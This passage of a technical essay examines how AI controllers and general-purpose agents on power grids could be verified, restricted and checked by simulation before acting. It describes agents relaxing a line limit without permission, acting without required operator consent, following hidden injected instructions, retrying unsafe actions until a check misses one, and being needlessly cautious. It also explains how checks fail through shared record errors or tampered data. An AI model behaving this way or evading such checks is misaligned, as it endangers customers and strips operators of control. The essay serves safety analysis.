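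Whether a utility should rely more on operating records or on advance studies therefore depends on how much of the grid a device can affect. A utility can learn from thousands of relay operations because the grid survives the mistakes, but it has to rely mostly on studies to justify a scheme that may black out a city the first time it acts.

Even a good study leaves the problem of knowing when the grid has moved outside the conditions the study covers. The San Onofre scheme measured current and the Spanish relays measured frequency, but neither measurement could show that the planned action no longer suited the grid.

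## Trying the same study on learned controllers and general-purpose AI

The devices at San Onofre and in Spain were operating outside the conditions that had been studied, but an engineer who knew their settings and measurements could have predicted every action. Engineers usually take this predictability for granted, so they can put most of their effort into studying the grid. With an AI system, they would also have to study how the system itself behaves.

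### What a grid study assumes about the device

A study of a relay or RAS relies on five assumptions, two of which are that the inputs and the possible actions are fixed. The Jim Bridger scheme reads a known list of line outages, power flows and generator outputs, so engineers know which quantities to vary in their simulations. It can trip only the units on a separate fixed list.

Engineers also assume the rule connecting inputs to actions stays the same until somebody deliberately changes it. Otherwise a test in March would be poor evidence about an action in July. They assume the action's effect has a limit they can calculate, such as the 31.1 percent of demand that the main western load shedding plan can disconnect. Finally, they assume their simulator represents the setting in which the device will work, which for a relay is mostly the physics of the grid.

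Real devices don't always satisfy these assumptions. Nobody had calculated the effect of the San Onofre scheme, and many of the PNNL team's models of the western grid were unfit for dynamic simulation. But engineers can check each assumption for a relay or RAS and often correct the problem when an assumption fails.

A *learned controller* is a trained model with fixed inputs, fixed possible outputs and one job. The table compares it with the two conventional devices and with a general-purpose agent.

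| Assumption | Fault relay | RAS | Learned controller | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | Current and voltage at one location | Listed outages, flows and equipment status | A set list of measurements | Anything its tools can retrieve, including free text |
| Fixed actions | Open certain breakers | Trip listed generators or customers, or split the grid | A set menu or range | Any sequence of commands its tools accept |
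| Unchanging rule | Yes, between changes of settings | Yes, between changes of logic or coefficients | Yes, if training stops before deployment | Not if its memory, tools, instructions or model change |
| Bounded effect | Usually one element | Limited by design, but may be regional | Limited by the equipment it controls | Limited only by its access |
| Representative simulator | Usually good for faults and flows | Good where engineers have validated the models | The same, but training may exploit the simulator's errors | A grid simulator leaves out the documents, markets and people the agent deals with |

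In principle, then, a learned controller is much closer to a RAS than to an agent. It differs from a RAS mainly in its rule. An engineer can read the Jim Bridger formula and see what each coefficient does, but a trained network may contain thousands or millions of numbers, none of which means much by itself.

### A controller trained to shed load

Researchers have trained many such controllers for one grid emergency, in which voltage stays very low for several seconds after breakers have cleared a short circuit. The usual cause is air conditioners, whose motors stall when the voltage dips and then hold it down by drawing a lot of current. Utilities can respond with *undervoltage load shedding*, in which relays disconnect customers according to fixed rules. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says these rules generally don't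 give the best solution and may disconnect essential customers unnecessarily.

An alternative is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for each result, and gradually adjusts its choices to score higher. For load shedding, the score typically rises as voltage recovers and falls as more demand is disconnected.

*Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a controller of this type, tested on a small grid with four generators and a larger one with 68 *buses*, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The controller receives voltage measurements. Once a second, it decides whether to disconnect demand at each of four buses on the small grid, so it has 16 (2⁴) possible actions. It has three hidden layers of 60, 30 and 15 artificial neurons, which makes it tiny by modern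 AI standards.

The controller trained on 3,500 simulated emergencies. Each covered 15 seconds of grid behavior in steps of 0.01 seconds, for a total of nearly 15 hours, far more than a real grid would probably provide. The researchers varied the location of the fault, its duration (0.05 to 0.07 seconds) and the demand beforehand (90 to 120 percent of its usual level).

The controller chooses among 16 actions at each of 15 decisions, so it could in principle produce 16¹⁵ sequences, or more than a billion billion. Engineers don't have to simulate them all, because once training stops, the controller produces only one sequence for any given emergency, as a RAS does. They can concentrate on choosing which emergencies to simulate.

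That choice raises the same problems as before. A fault of 0.05 to 0.07 seconds lasts three or four cycles at 60 hertz, which is normal when relays and breakers work properly. NERC's planning standard also covers faults that last longer because a breaker sticks, so engineers would need to study those too before they could use this controller in place of a RAS.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020) reports a test of this kind on another controller. The researchers simulated a 0.15-second fault at bus 7 that had not occurred in training. The controller still restored the voltage, and did so better than a version trained without an explicit safety term in its score. This is encouraging, but it is only one fault, and it would be stronger evidence if there were some reason to expect similar behavior at other buses, such as bus 8.

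Training also makes the simulator's errors more dangerous. An engineer who designs a RAS can reject an action that makes no physical sense, even if it works in the simulation. A learning program keeps whatever scores well, so it may choose an action that works in the simulation only because the model of some generator is wrong. Testing the controller in the same simulator won't reveal the error.

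Newer studies test controllers in conditions that differ more from their training. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026), the controller receives 37 numbers describing demand and sets each of ten generators to one of five power levels. The researchers froze the controller after training and tested it with less certain demand data than it had trained on. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports testing a controller on a large transmission grid that it had never trained on, with a separate safety check on its actions.

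According to *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one central controller for a large grid could take unacceptably long to train. Several local controllers are easier to train, but without coordination they may disconnect too many customers in one area and too few in another. Testing each local controller separately before approving it would not reveal this problem.

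### Proving a property for a whole range of inputs

A neural network might behave differently in emergencies that engineers didn't simulate, however many they did. *Neural-network verification* addresses this by proving that a property holds for every input in a chosen range. The proof uses the network's weights, so it doesn't depend on a sample of tests.

Suppose a controller measures the overload on a line, x, which may be anything from 0 to 200 MW, and calculates how much demand to disconnect. It has two neurons, a and b, which output zero whenever their result would be negative:

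a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 100)

The controller disconnects y = a − 1.5b megawatts. We want to prove that it never disconnects more than 120 MW.

A quick estimate combines the largest possible a, 200, with the smallest possible b, 0. That gives 200 − 1.5 × 0, or 200 MW, which is too high to prove anything. These two values never occur together, because a reaches 200 only when b is at its largest, 100.

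We can solve this by splitting the range at 100 MW, where b switches on. Below 100 MW, b is zero, so y equals x and can't exceed 100 MW. Above 100 MW, y = x − 1.5(x − 100) = 150 − 0.5x, which falls from 100 MW to 50 MW as the overload grows. The controller therefore never disconnects more than 100 MW, and we know this for every x in the range without testing each value.

We might also want the controller to disconnect at least 60 MW whenever the overload is 100 MW or more. It would pass tests at 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 MW, but the same calculation shows that it disconnects only 50 MW when the overload is 200 MW, the worst in the range.

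Practical verifiers work in a similar way on much larger networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on one of the leading tools, which calculates linear bounds on a network's output over a box-shaped range of inputs. If the bounds are inconclusive, the tool splits the box and tries again, processing tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once on a GPU.

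Each neuron that might switch on or off within the range can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 750 such neurons could have up to 2⁷⁵⁰ cases, or about 10²²⁶. Verifiers avoid checking most of them because a rough limit is often enough to clear a large region at once. Still, *E-Globe* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Many verification attempts end with the result "unknown".

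A limit on how quickly the output can change, which mathematicians call a *Lipschitz constant*, also gives a formal reason to extend a test result to nearby inputs. In the example, changing the overload by 1 MW never changes the output by more than 1 MW. If a test at an overload of 50 MW shows the controller disconnecting 50 MW, that is 70 MW below the permitted maximum of 120 MW. The output must therefore also be at or below the maximum for every overload within 70 MW of the tested one.

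In *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) use this idea to predict the state of a grid after it loses a line. They train one neural network on the grid with every line in service. To represent an outage, they adjust the power entering the grid at the lost line's two ends, run the network, use its output to improve the adjustment, and repeat. If the network's output changes slowly enough with its input, the repetitions must settle on a single answer.

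Rahman and colleagues certified that condition for every single-line outage they tested on a standard 118-bus grid. The certificate guarantees that the calculation will settle, but not that the answer will be accurate. They rely on numerical tests as evidence of accuracy.

### How large a network can researchers verify?

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) introduced the first exact worst-case guarantees, over all permitted inputs, for neural networks that predict how much each generator should produce. These networks used a simplified grid model that leaves out voltage. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reports a verification tool that is more than 100 times faster than a leading general-purpose solver.

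*Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) is about making exact verification work on larger grids. It describes these networks as black boxes whose worst-case performance is hard to assess across all the inputs they might receive.

Guarantees are harder to calculate for the full alternating-current model because voltage and power don't vary in proportion. The largest grid for which researchers have calculated guarantees on every operating limit in this model appears to have 793 buses. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers of 250 neurons to predict this grid's voltages when generators meet demand at the lowest cost. Demand at each location could range from 60 to 100 percent of its nominal level.

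Researchers trained one network in the usual way and another with an added penalty based on the worst violation that a fast verifier could not rule out. In 5,000 tests, the ordinary network's voltages went outside their limits by at most 1 percent of normal voltage, compared with up to 5 percent for the penalized network, so anyone choosing on test results would have picked the ordinary one.

Verification reversed the ranking. The verifier could guarantee only that the ordinary network's error would stay below 5,300 percent of normal voltage, a bound too loose to be useful. For the penalized network, it could guarantee an error below 35 percent, or about 121 kV on a 345 kV line. That network's true worst case lies between the 5 percent seen in tests and the 35 percent that the verifier could prove. Giraud and colleagues accept that the 35 percent bound may have to be lowered before widespread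 use.

They had more success on smaller grids. For a 57-bus grid, they proved that the penalized network would never predict an overloaded line. But this guarantee covers the network's predictions, which may not match the real grid. On the 793-bus grid, the penalized network's predictions matched the active power demand at individual locations about 85 percent on average. The guarantees also cover only one arrangement of lines, because the networks take demand as input and have no information about outages.

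Some researchers verify neural networks built around a map of the grid. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) provides the first guarantees for one such type when data about both buses and lines may be slightly wrong. The largest grid in the study has 118 buses, and the proof assumes that its connections don't change.

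Utilities often care more about the harm a neural network could cause than about its numerical errors. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that choose which power lines to switch off to prevent wildfires. Calculating the best choice exactly takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, while a trained network answers very quickly. They searched for the demand and fire risks at which the network's choices would cut off the most customers, even after operators rearranged generation as well as they could.

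Chevalier and colleagues' search handled networks with up to 9.6 million parameters and always found worse cases than random sampling did. But it guarantees only that the true worst case is at least as bad as the one it finds. The search can therefore show that a network is dangerous, but finding nothing alarming doesn't prove that the network is safe.

None of these proofs covers the combined behavior of a controller and a grid in the seconds after a fault, and engineers would need such a proof for load shedding. Researchers can calculate outer limits on all the paths a grid's voltages and frequency might take, but *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes this as feasible for models of moderate size and cites a demonstration on 30 buses. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) proves results for small systems and relies on empirical checks for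 medium-sized ones, because proofs quickly become harder as systems grow.

Engineers can do much of the usual grid study for learned controllers and also prove some properties of the controller itself. On a large grid, they would still have to rely mainly on simulation and limits on what the controller can disconnect.

### Why counting inputs is not the main obstacle for agents

Simulations could not cover a noticeable fraction of the inputs a general-purpose agent might receive, and that alone might make it seem impossible to study. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, an input of 1,000 tokens can take 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

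But a relay's possible inputs can't all be listed either, since a current can take infinitely many values. Engineers can still test the relay because they know its threshold. If it is set to trip at 1,000 amperes and they confirm that it stays closed at 990 and opens at 1,010, they have good reason to expect the right response at currents they haven't tested, such as 500 and 3,000 amperes.

Engineers have no comparable reason with text, because how much the wording changes is a poor guide to whether the agent should change what it does. "Line 12 is back in service" and "Line 12 is not back in service" differ by one short word, yet the right response to one may be dangerous after the other. Two long messages with hardly a word in common may also require the same action.

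This also limits what a proof could offer. The two-neuron controller's output changed slowly with its input, which was reassuring. The same property would make an agent worse, because a small change to a message, such as adding the word "not", can call for a very different action. Engineers want the agent to respond sharply to some small changes and ignore others, but they have no list of which changes belong in each group.

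Researchers could also measure the distance between messages using the lists of numbers that a language model converts tokens into. A verifier could in principle prove something about every input close to a message's numbers, but that region might contain no other sentence that anyone would write. Size is a further barrier, because the models behind general-purpose agents typically have billions of parameters, while the network in the largest full voltage study had only 750 hidden neurons.

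Another approach is to define the situations in which an agent may work. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points to safety standards that require developers to define a system's operating domain, detect when the system has left it and switch to a safe fallback. Such a domain is similar to a studied envelope. For an agent, however, somebody would have to decide whether a new message falls inside the domain, which brings back the problem of judging which messages are alike. Al-Refai and colleagues also found little use of formal verification for agents in any of the four engineering fields they surveyed, including power systems.

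### The frozen-object argument

A different objection concerns the agent itself. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A-CPES* that earlier grid automation always gave engineers something they could freeze. An optimization program has a goal and a set of constraints, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning has a list of actions and a set of weights, the numbers fixed by training. Engineers can review and test these, seal the tested version and install exactly that one.

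Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent offers nothing of the kind, because its behavior on a given day depends on what it has read, what it remembers from earlier sessions, which tools it has and which other agents it has given work to. It also decides which problem to solve. They would therefore keep agents out of the fastest protection and frequency control, and see them as useful for decisions that take minutes to days.

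Their most telling example concerns a problem with no solution. A city might need 700 MW, for example, when a local plant can supply 80 MW and the only remaining transmission line can safely carry 600 MW. The city would be 20 MW short however the generators were adjusted. A conventional optimization program would report that it had found no solution, and a dispatcher would then decide whether to cut off some customers or let the line run above its limit for a while.

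An agent could raise the limit in its calculation to 630 MW and rerun the program, which would then find a solution with 620 MW on the line. This plan would pass a software check against the limits in the agent's version of the problem. Zhang and colleagues call this exercising an authority that nobody granted. A controller with a fixed menu of actions might also overload the line, but a check would catch it because the limit would still be 600 MW.

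The danger depends on whether the agent can change the limits. If the checking software keeps its own copy of the 600 MW limit and the agent cannot edit it, the software will reject the plan. Instructing the agent to leave the limits alone isn't enough, because, as *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) points out, prompts are not enforceable constraints. Raising the limit might even have been the right decision, because lines can often carry extra power for a short time, but the operators would object to the agent doing so without permission or notice.

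Zhang and colleagues present this failure as a prediction because existing agents of this kind act only on simulators. They also exaggerate when they call the older objects "exhaustively testable", since nobody has tested every condition at Jim Bridger and verifiers leave many questions about frozen networks unanswered.

### Could an operator freeze the agent?

An operator could keep most of what changes in an agent constant by fixing the model, its instructions and the random numbers it uses, making its memory read-only, preventing updates to its tools and forbidding it to delegate. Apart from small differences in how computers round numbers, the agent would then respond to the same input in the same way every time, as a RAS does.

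This would be worth doing because investigators could replay an incident exactly, whereas most utilities reportedly could not reconstruct one today. It would also prevent the agent from gradually developing behavior that nobody had approved, which Zhang and colleagues expect when memory builds up across sessions. They recommend recording the inputs, retrieved documents, model version and random seed behind each decision, and retesting an agent whenever its memory or tools change.

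Freezing the agent would not make it predictable, though, because it would still read new outage reports, weather warnings and messages. Engineers would have no basis for inferring its response to one message from its response to another, so replay can show only how it handled past messages.

A frozen version would also go out of date. If the developer replaced the model, any response might change, so the operator would have to repeat the whole study or keep using the old model. By contrast, when the owner of a RAS changes one threshold, an engineer can work out which responses will change.

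The operator would also have to restrict the agent's inputs and actions to restore the other assumptions. The agent might receive only a few dozen voltage measurements and be able to disconnect only four blocks of customers. Engineers could then test it like the load-shedding controller, in thousands of simulated emergencies. But by then they would have turned a general-purpose agent into a very large learned controller, and a small purpose-built network would be faster and easier to verify.

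Zhang and colleagues think such restrictions defeat the purpose of using an agent. They divide an agent's work into seven parts, from accepting a goal to remembering what worked, and argue that an agent missing any of them is ineffective. Without memory, for example, it would start from nothing in each cycle. This seems too strong, since the agents that review outage requests at CAISO reportedly save analysts time by flagging anomalies, even though people make every final decision. But restricting an agent's inputs would remove the main reason for using one in an emergency nobody had planned for.

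As an intermediate option, operators can leave the agent's inputs open and restrict only its actions. Suppose the agent can read anything, but can only disconnect any of four blocks of customers and cannot reconnect them. However it reasons, it can leave the grid in only 16 arrangements. Engineers could simulate all 16 at many operating points without predicting which one the agent would choose. Planners already test RAS for inadvertent operation, and this would extend that test to every action the agent can take.

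If the grid survived every simulated case, the operator would have good evidence that the agent could not cause a wide blackout, even if it acted for bad reasons. But the simulations would not show that the agent would act when needed, so the grid would have to meet its requirements without the agent's help, just as it must meet them without schemes that exist only for extreme events.

Zhang and colleagues propose a broader version, in which engineers review and freeze the agent's permission instead of the agent itself. The permission would list the kinds of problem the agent may pose, the constraints it may relax, the limits it must respect throughout a sequence of actions, and the resources it may promise to others. In the city example, it would specify whether the agent may raise the 600 MW limit, and by how much.

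Engineers could easily study a permission in advance if it covered only a few actions. A permission broad enough for unforeseen emergencies might allow thousands of switching and generation changes in any order, too many to simulate beforehand. Engineers would have to wait to run the simulation until the agent had proposed a particular action on a particular grid.

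## Simulating each AI action just before it is carried out

Just before an agent's proposed action is carried out, software usually simulates it on an up-to-date computer model of the grid. The software sends the command to the equipment only if the predicted result stays within set limits. Otherwise it blocks the command and alerts a person.

### How control rooms already simulate the present grid

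Control rooms have made similar calculations for years. NERC requires transmission operators to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reports that most do so every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if a calculation fails. A program called a *state estimator* first combines thousands of measurements into the most consistent picture of the grid. *Real-time contingency analysis* then recalculates the power flows and voltages for each contingency. On the western grid, one run may cover more than 9,000 contingencies.

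According to NERC's *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper* (2021), the assessment must reflect current outages, equipment ratings and the status of relays and remedial action schemes. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, and its *Operating Procedure Manual* (2026) also requires operators to rerun the contingency and stability tools after any major change in how the grid is connected.

Operators also use simulation to test their own plans. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, one of three parallel lines is out of service and the other two are each at 70 percent of their limit. An operator can estimate that losing another line would load the last one to 140 percent. The computer calculates 134.8 percent, presumably because some of the power would take other routes. The operator then chooses a remedy and, if time allows, tries it on a saved copy of the grid's current state before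 operating any equipment. The proposal for AI agents would automate this last step, without a person who might notice that a result looks wrong.

These calculations have known gaps. Contingency analysis usually compares the steady flows before and after a failure, so it assumes that the grid gets safely from one to the other. Anderson and colleagues add that it checks only limits that are already defined, and that it generally doesn't remove equipment that would trip because of the first failure.

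Dynamic simulation can fill some of these gaps, but it is harder to run in real time. ERCOT assesses stability every 10 minutes, but it did not add a tool that simulates whether generators stay in step until November 2024. *Online Stability Assessment at ERCOT* (Madam, 2025) explains that the online tools calculate only some of the stability limits and the rest still come from advance studies. The calculations need a lot of computing power, some inverter-based plants have no suitable model, and engineers must keep the dynamic models consistent with a network model that changes every week.

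Chubu Electric in Japan has let equipment act automatically on such simulations since 1995. *Development of Transient Stability Controller System (TSC) Based on On-Line Stability Calculation* (Ota, Inoue and colleagues, 1995) describes a central computer that simulated faults on the 500 kV grid every five minutes and selected which generators to trip after each fault. *Power System Technologies for Reliable Supply of Electric Power and Wide-area Grids* (Horii, Yatsu and Aihara, 2013) reports that a later version simulates about 100 faults and sends new instructions to substations every 30 seconds.

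Chubu's engineers therefore don't have to guess months ahead what the operating point will be when lightning strikes. But they still choose the faults to simulate, and the scheme can take only a few kinds of action. An agent that could propose any switching or generation change would rely on the simulation for much more.

### What the check can guarantee

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives a precise version of the guarantee. Let x be the grid's current state and a the proposed action. The model predicts the next state, f(x, a). Engineers define a set S of acceptable states, such as those in which every line is within its rating. The check releases the action only if it is a valid command and f(x, a) is in S.

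The check guarantees that no released action will take the grid outside S, provided that every command has to pass the check, the equipment responds to no other commands, and the model correctly predicts every quantity used to define S. This follows because the check releases an action only when the predicted state is in S, and the real state matches the prediction. For the result to be safe in the ordinary sense, S also has to rule out everything that could cause serious harm.

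None of these conditions concerns the agent, so the guarantee would hold even if the agent were confused, badly trained or following instructions hidden in a document. This is the approach's main attraction, since engineers can't reliably predict what an agent will do.

Ordinary software can make sure every command is checked. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control layer between language models and a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. The layer ran only approved tools, limited the number of steps and required an operator's consent for any action with side effects. These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models. Without the layer, the main model carried out the action without consent in all 45 runs that should have required it. The layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per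 request.

That experiment tested whether an agent could get around the rules, and a person still judged whether each action was wise. Automatic release relies on the model and the limits instead of a person's judgment.

The check can detect only the dangers that its limits cover. TwinGridShield's limits cover line flows, generator output, disconnected parts of the grid and the amount of demand cut off, with a separate limit for critical customers. Its simplified grid model doesn't calculate voltage or reactive power, so the check would have missed the rising voltage that started the Iberian blackout.

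### What happens when the model is wrong

Rafy tested the check on a standard 14-bus grid with five generators and 20 branches. A random program stood in for the language model. In 500 trials representing an agent under attack, Rafy set the program to choose an unsafe action 84 percent of the time, and it did so 421 times. A format check alone let all 421 through, because every one was a valid command. A filter for suspicious wording let through 210. TwinGridShield released none, and typically took less than a millisecond to check an action.

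The zero result shows that the software worked as designed, but is weak evidence of safety on a real grid. Rafy used the same model to decide which actions were unsafe and to check them, so an error in the model could not have shown up in the result.

In a second experiment, the real grid's values differed from those in the check's model. The table shows how many of the actually unsafe actions the check accepted.

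| Size of the error | Demand at each bus wrong by up to this much | True line ratings lower than modeled by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand did less damage than errors in line ratings, which were all in the same direction, because some demand errors were too high and others too low, so they partly canceled out. If the model rates a line at 500 MW when it can carry only 400 MW, the check will accept an action that puts 450 MW on it.

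Ratings could realistically be wrong. NERC's *Consideration of Actual Field Conditions in Determination of Facility Ratings* (2010) warned that differences between the design of transmission lines and their condition in the field might be significant and widespread. An operator could guard against a 20 percent error by having the check reduce every rating by 20 percent, but the check would then block many safe actions where the ratings were right. Rafy considers that trade-off a matter of operating policy.

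### Errors that the agent and the check share

A check on an agent's proposed action is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the agent's. Suppose an agent proposes an unsafe action one time in ten and the check misses one unsafe action in ten. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, an unsafe action gets through about once in 100 proposals. If the same wrong record causes both, an unsafe action could get through as often as once in ten proposals. The three voting controllers at Jim Bridger are also vulnerable to errors with a shared cause.

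Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured the effect of such shared errors on a simulated 123-bus *feeder*, a local network that delivers power to homes and businesses. Groups of the feeder's 26 solar plants asked to raise their output, which raises the local voltage. That voltage must stay within 5 percent of normal. Xia used one model as the "true" feeder and ran the check on a separate model built from the operator's records and measurements. All 1,654 requests were close to the voltage limit so that small errors would matter.

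With accurate records, the ordinary check approved 3 percent of the unsafe requests and refused 3 percent of the safe ones. A feeder has three live conductors, called *phases*, and many small solar plants connect to only one. Xia then introduced a common clerical error, listing a plant on the wrong phase. This error makes the model predict a voltage rise on a conductor that may have room for it, while the real rise happens on another. The ordinary check approved 42 percent of the unsafe requests in these cases. An agent that consulted the same records would have had the same wrong information.

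Xia's improved check adds readings from customers' electricity meters. Suppose the model estimates the present voltage at 104.0 percent of normal and predicts a rise of 0.8 percentage points, to an acceptable 104.8 percent. If a nearby meter reads 104.4 percent, the same rise gives 105.2 percent, and the check rejects the request.

The meter readings were only partly independent of the operator's records, because those records are also used to identify each meter's phase. When the records had the wrong phase, adding the readings reduced the share of unsafe requests approved from 42 to 28 percent. The check therefore also carries out a quarter or half of the requested increase as a trial and compares the measured voltage change with the prediction. With both the readings and the trial, it approved 12 percent of the unsafe requests. Many of the remaining mistakes followed a quarter-size trial,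 in which the voltage change was often too small to distinguish from meter error.

The improved check also refused more safe requests, rejecting 22 percent of them with accurate records and 30 percent with wrong-phase records. Many of the refusals with wrong-phase records deserved a person's attention anyway, because the model was wrong. A simple safety margin of 0.5 percent of normal voltage gave similar protection against wrong-phase records, approving 13 percent of the unsafe requests, but it refused 51 percent of the safe ones when the records were accurate. All these rates would be lower in ordinary use, since few requests would fall so close to the limit.

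When the records instead gave the wrong switch positions, the measurements disagreed with the model so badly that the ordinary check detected the error. It refused all requests, safe and unsafe, and would have kept refusing them until somebody corrected the records. Xia also found that deliberate tampering with data defeated the ordinary check far more often than honest mistakes did, and that independent readings restored most of the protection.

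### Do agents check for themselves?

Xia gave the same requests, and tools that included the meters, to three of Anthropic's language models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The models did not have to use the meters, but did in 89 to 100 percent of runs. When the records listed the wrong phase, a simple program that trusted the grid model caused violations in 13 of 23 unsafe cases. Haiku did so in four, Sonnet in one and Opus in none.

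These agents were also needlessly cautious when the records were accurate, allowing only 68 to 76 percent of the extra solar output that would have been safe. The simple program allowed 96 percent when it had to pass the improved check.

In a further test, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the improved check as a tool, optional in some runs and compulsory in others. Haiku used it in 93 percent of the optional runs and Sonnet in all of them. Compulsory use did not reduce violations. Under wrong-phase records, Haiku caused 9 violations in 50 unsafe cases when the check was optional and 11 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet caused 10 and 13 respectively. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Almost all the violations came from actions that the check had approved.

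For agents as careful as these, a better check would therefore prevent more harm than stricter enforcement. Enforcement still matters because an operator can't count on every agent, or every later version of the same agent, to be this careful. In the same 50 cases, the program that never consulted the check caused 18 violations when use was optional and none when it was compulsory, because it could no longer act.

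### Sequences and the states in between

Software that checks each action separately can approve a harmful combination. Suppose a line rated at 600 MW is carrying 500 MW, and two agents each propose a change that would add 60 MW. If the software checks both against the same picture of the grid, each appears to bring the line to 560 MW, but together they bring it to 620 MW. The software can prevent this by handling one action at a time and updating the model after each.

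Even with updating, an agent could reach a dead end. It might use up a region's spare generation in steps that each keep the grid within its limits, then have none left when a power plant fails. To catch this, the check would have to simulate several steps ahead. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are 3.2 million sequences of five. The check could cover only the agent's planned sequence, provided the agent states its whole plan and the grid doesn't change much along the way.

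The grid also has to be able to survive the next failure, which TwinGridShield doesn't test. It would release an action that kept every line within its rating but left the grid unable to withstand the loss of any one line. Control rooms already have a tool that tests for this, but using it to check each proposed action might require calculating thousands of contingencies.

An action can also be dangerous while it is being carried out, even if its result is safe. To move a substation from one supply line to another, an operator can usually connect the new line and then disconnect the old one. If the operator disconnects the old line first, everyone the substation serves loses power until the new line is connected, although the final arrangement is the same. Checking only the final state would give the same result for both plans.

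The same problem occurs within seconds of a single action. Anderson and colleagues describe cases in which voltage or frequency settles at an acceptable level after a failure, so contingency analysis shows no response from a RAS. On the real grid, the value first dips below the RAS's threshold long enough to trigger it. An agent's switching action could trigger a RAS in this way and leave the grid in a state that the check did not cover.

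Only dynamic simulation can reveal such effects, and its results need interpreting. ENTSO-E points out that control rooms have no stability expert available and no time for manual analysis, so the software needs fixed criteria for judging each simulation. Engineers would have to choose those criteria in advance, and during an automatic check nobody could judge whether an odd-looking result mattered.

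### Emergencies

TwinGridShield's rule works badly in an emergency. If a line is at 130 percent of its rating and an agent proposes a change that would bring it down to 110 percent, the check would block the change because the predicted state is still outside the limits, even though doing nothing is worse. A more suitable rule would compare the proposed action with inaction, but it would need a way to rank violations by severity. For example, it might have to weigh a small overload on one line against a blackout for a few thousand customers.

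The calculation is also more likely to fail when the grid is in trouble. If contingency analysis can't find a solution, either the model contains an error or the grid is close to voltage collapse, and operators usually call an engineer to find out which. IECSA's *Contingency Analysis* reported in about 2004 that fixing such failures often took many minutes and sometimes hours. More recently, a review by US regulators found that operators were ready for limited failures of their tools but needed other sources of data for rare failures lasting more than two hours, according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC, Regional Entity Staff Make Recommendations for Grid Operating Assessments*. An automatic check should block actions while its model is unusable, so operators need to be able to run the grid without the agent.

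Time is the other constraint. Xia notes that requesting a meter reading takes minutes. Operators generally have 15 minutes to correct a violation of the limits that keep outages from spreading. If each improved check took three minutes, an agent could take at most five actions in that time. An overload that must be corrected within several minutes might allow only one or two.

No such check could run in the fraction of a second that a RAS has to act. Chubu's engineers simulated the faults beforehand, so the equipment at the substations only has to look up the answer in a table. Hitachi's *Transient Stability Control System for Power Grid* gives 150 milliseconds as the time between being notified of a fault and ordering generators to shut down. An agent could help prepare such a table, and software could simulate every entry before storing it. But somebody would again have to list the faults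 in advance, which the check was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A warrant for the check

Before deploying an agent under this arrangement, an operator needs evidence that the check works. Engineers can gather much of that evidence as they do for a RAS, because the check has fixed inputs and a fixed rule. They can validate its grid model against recorded disturbances, review its limits and confirm that no command can bypass it. They can also plant errors in its records, as Rafy and Xia did, and count the unsafe actions it approves. If the operator later replaces the agent, the engineers don't have to start this work again.

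The measured error rates apply less widely than the guarantee, because they depend on which actions the agent proposes. Xia's rates came from requests near the voltage limit, and an agent that tries to get the most out of the grid will make many such requests. Repeated attempts are especially dangerous. Suppose a check misses 5 percent of unsafe actions, and an agent proposes a different unsafe action after each refusal. If the misses are independent, the agent has a 64 percent chance of getting one approved within 20 attempts. Operators should therefore limit the number of attempts and treat a run of refusals as a reason to suspend the agent.

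As with a RAS, the check justifies an action only as long as the model matches the grid. Running it every few minutes doesn't help if the model is out of date, because each run will repeat the same mistake.

An agent that proposed nothing would never fail the check. An operator who wants to load lines more heavily, relying on an agent to relieve them after a failure, therefore needs separate evidence that the agent will find a suitable action in time.

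## What trials before deployment can show about a general-purpose AI

An operator can gather evidence about the agent itself through trials. Testers sample situations the agent is likely to meet, run the agent in each one and count how often it fails. They don't have to list every condition in advance, because a fair sample can represent situations that no engineer thought of, much as a poll of 1,000 voters can represent a whole country. Examinations for human operators also rely on sampling.

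Trials suit a general-purpose agent partly because they measure the whole system, so they can catch a failure that arises only when a particular model, instruction and tool work together. Testers can also record a failure without understanding its cause. If an agent misreads a badly worded outage report and overloads a line, the trial counts as a failure whoever is to blame. In a simulator, testers can run thousands of trials without endangering customers.

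### From clean trials to a failure rate

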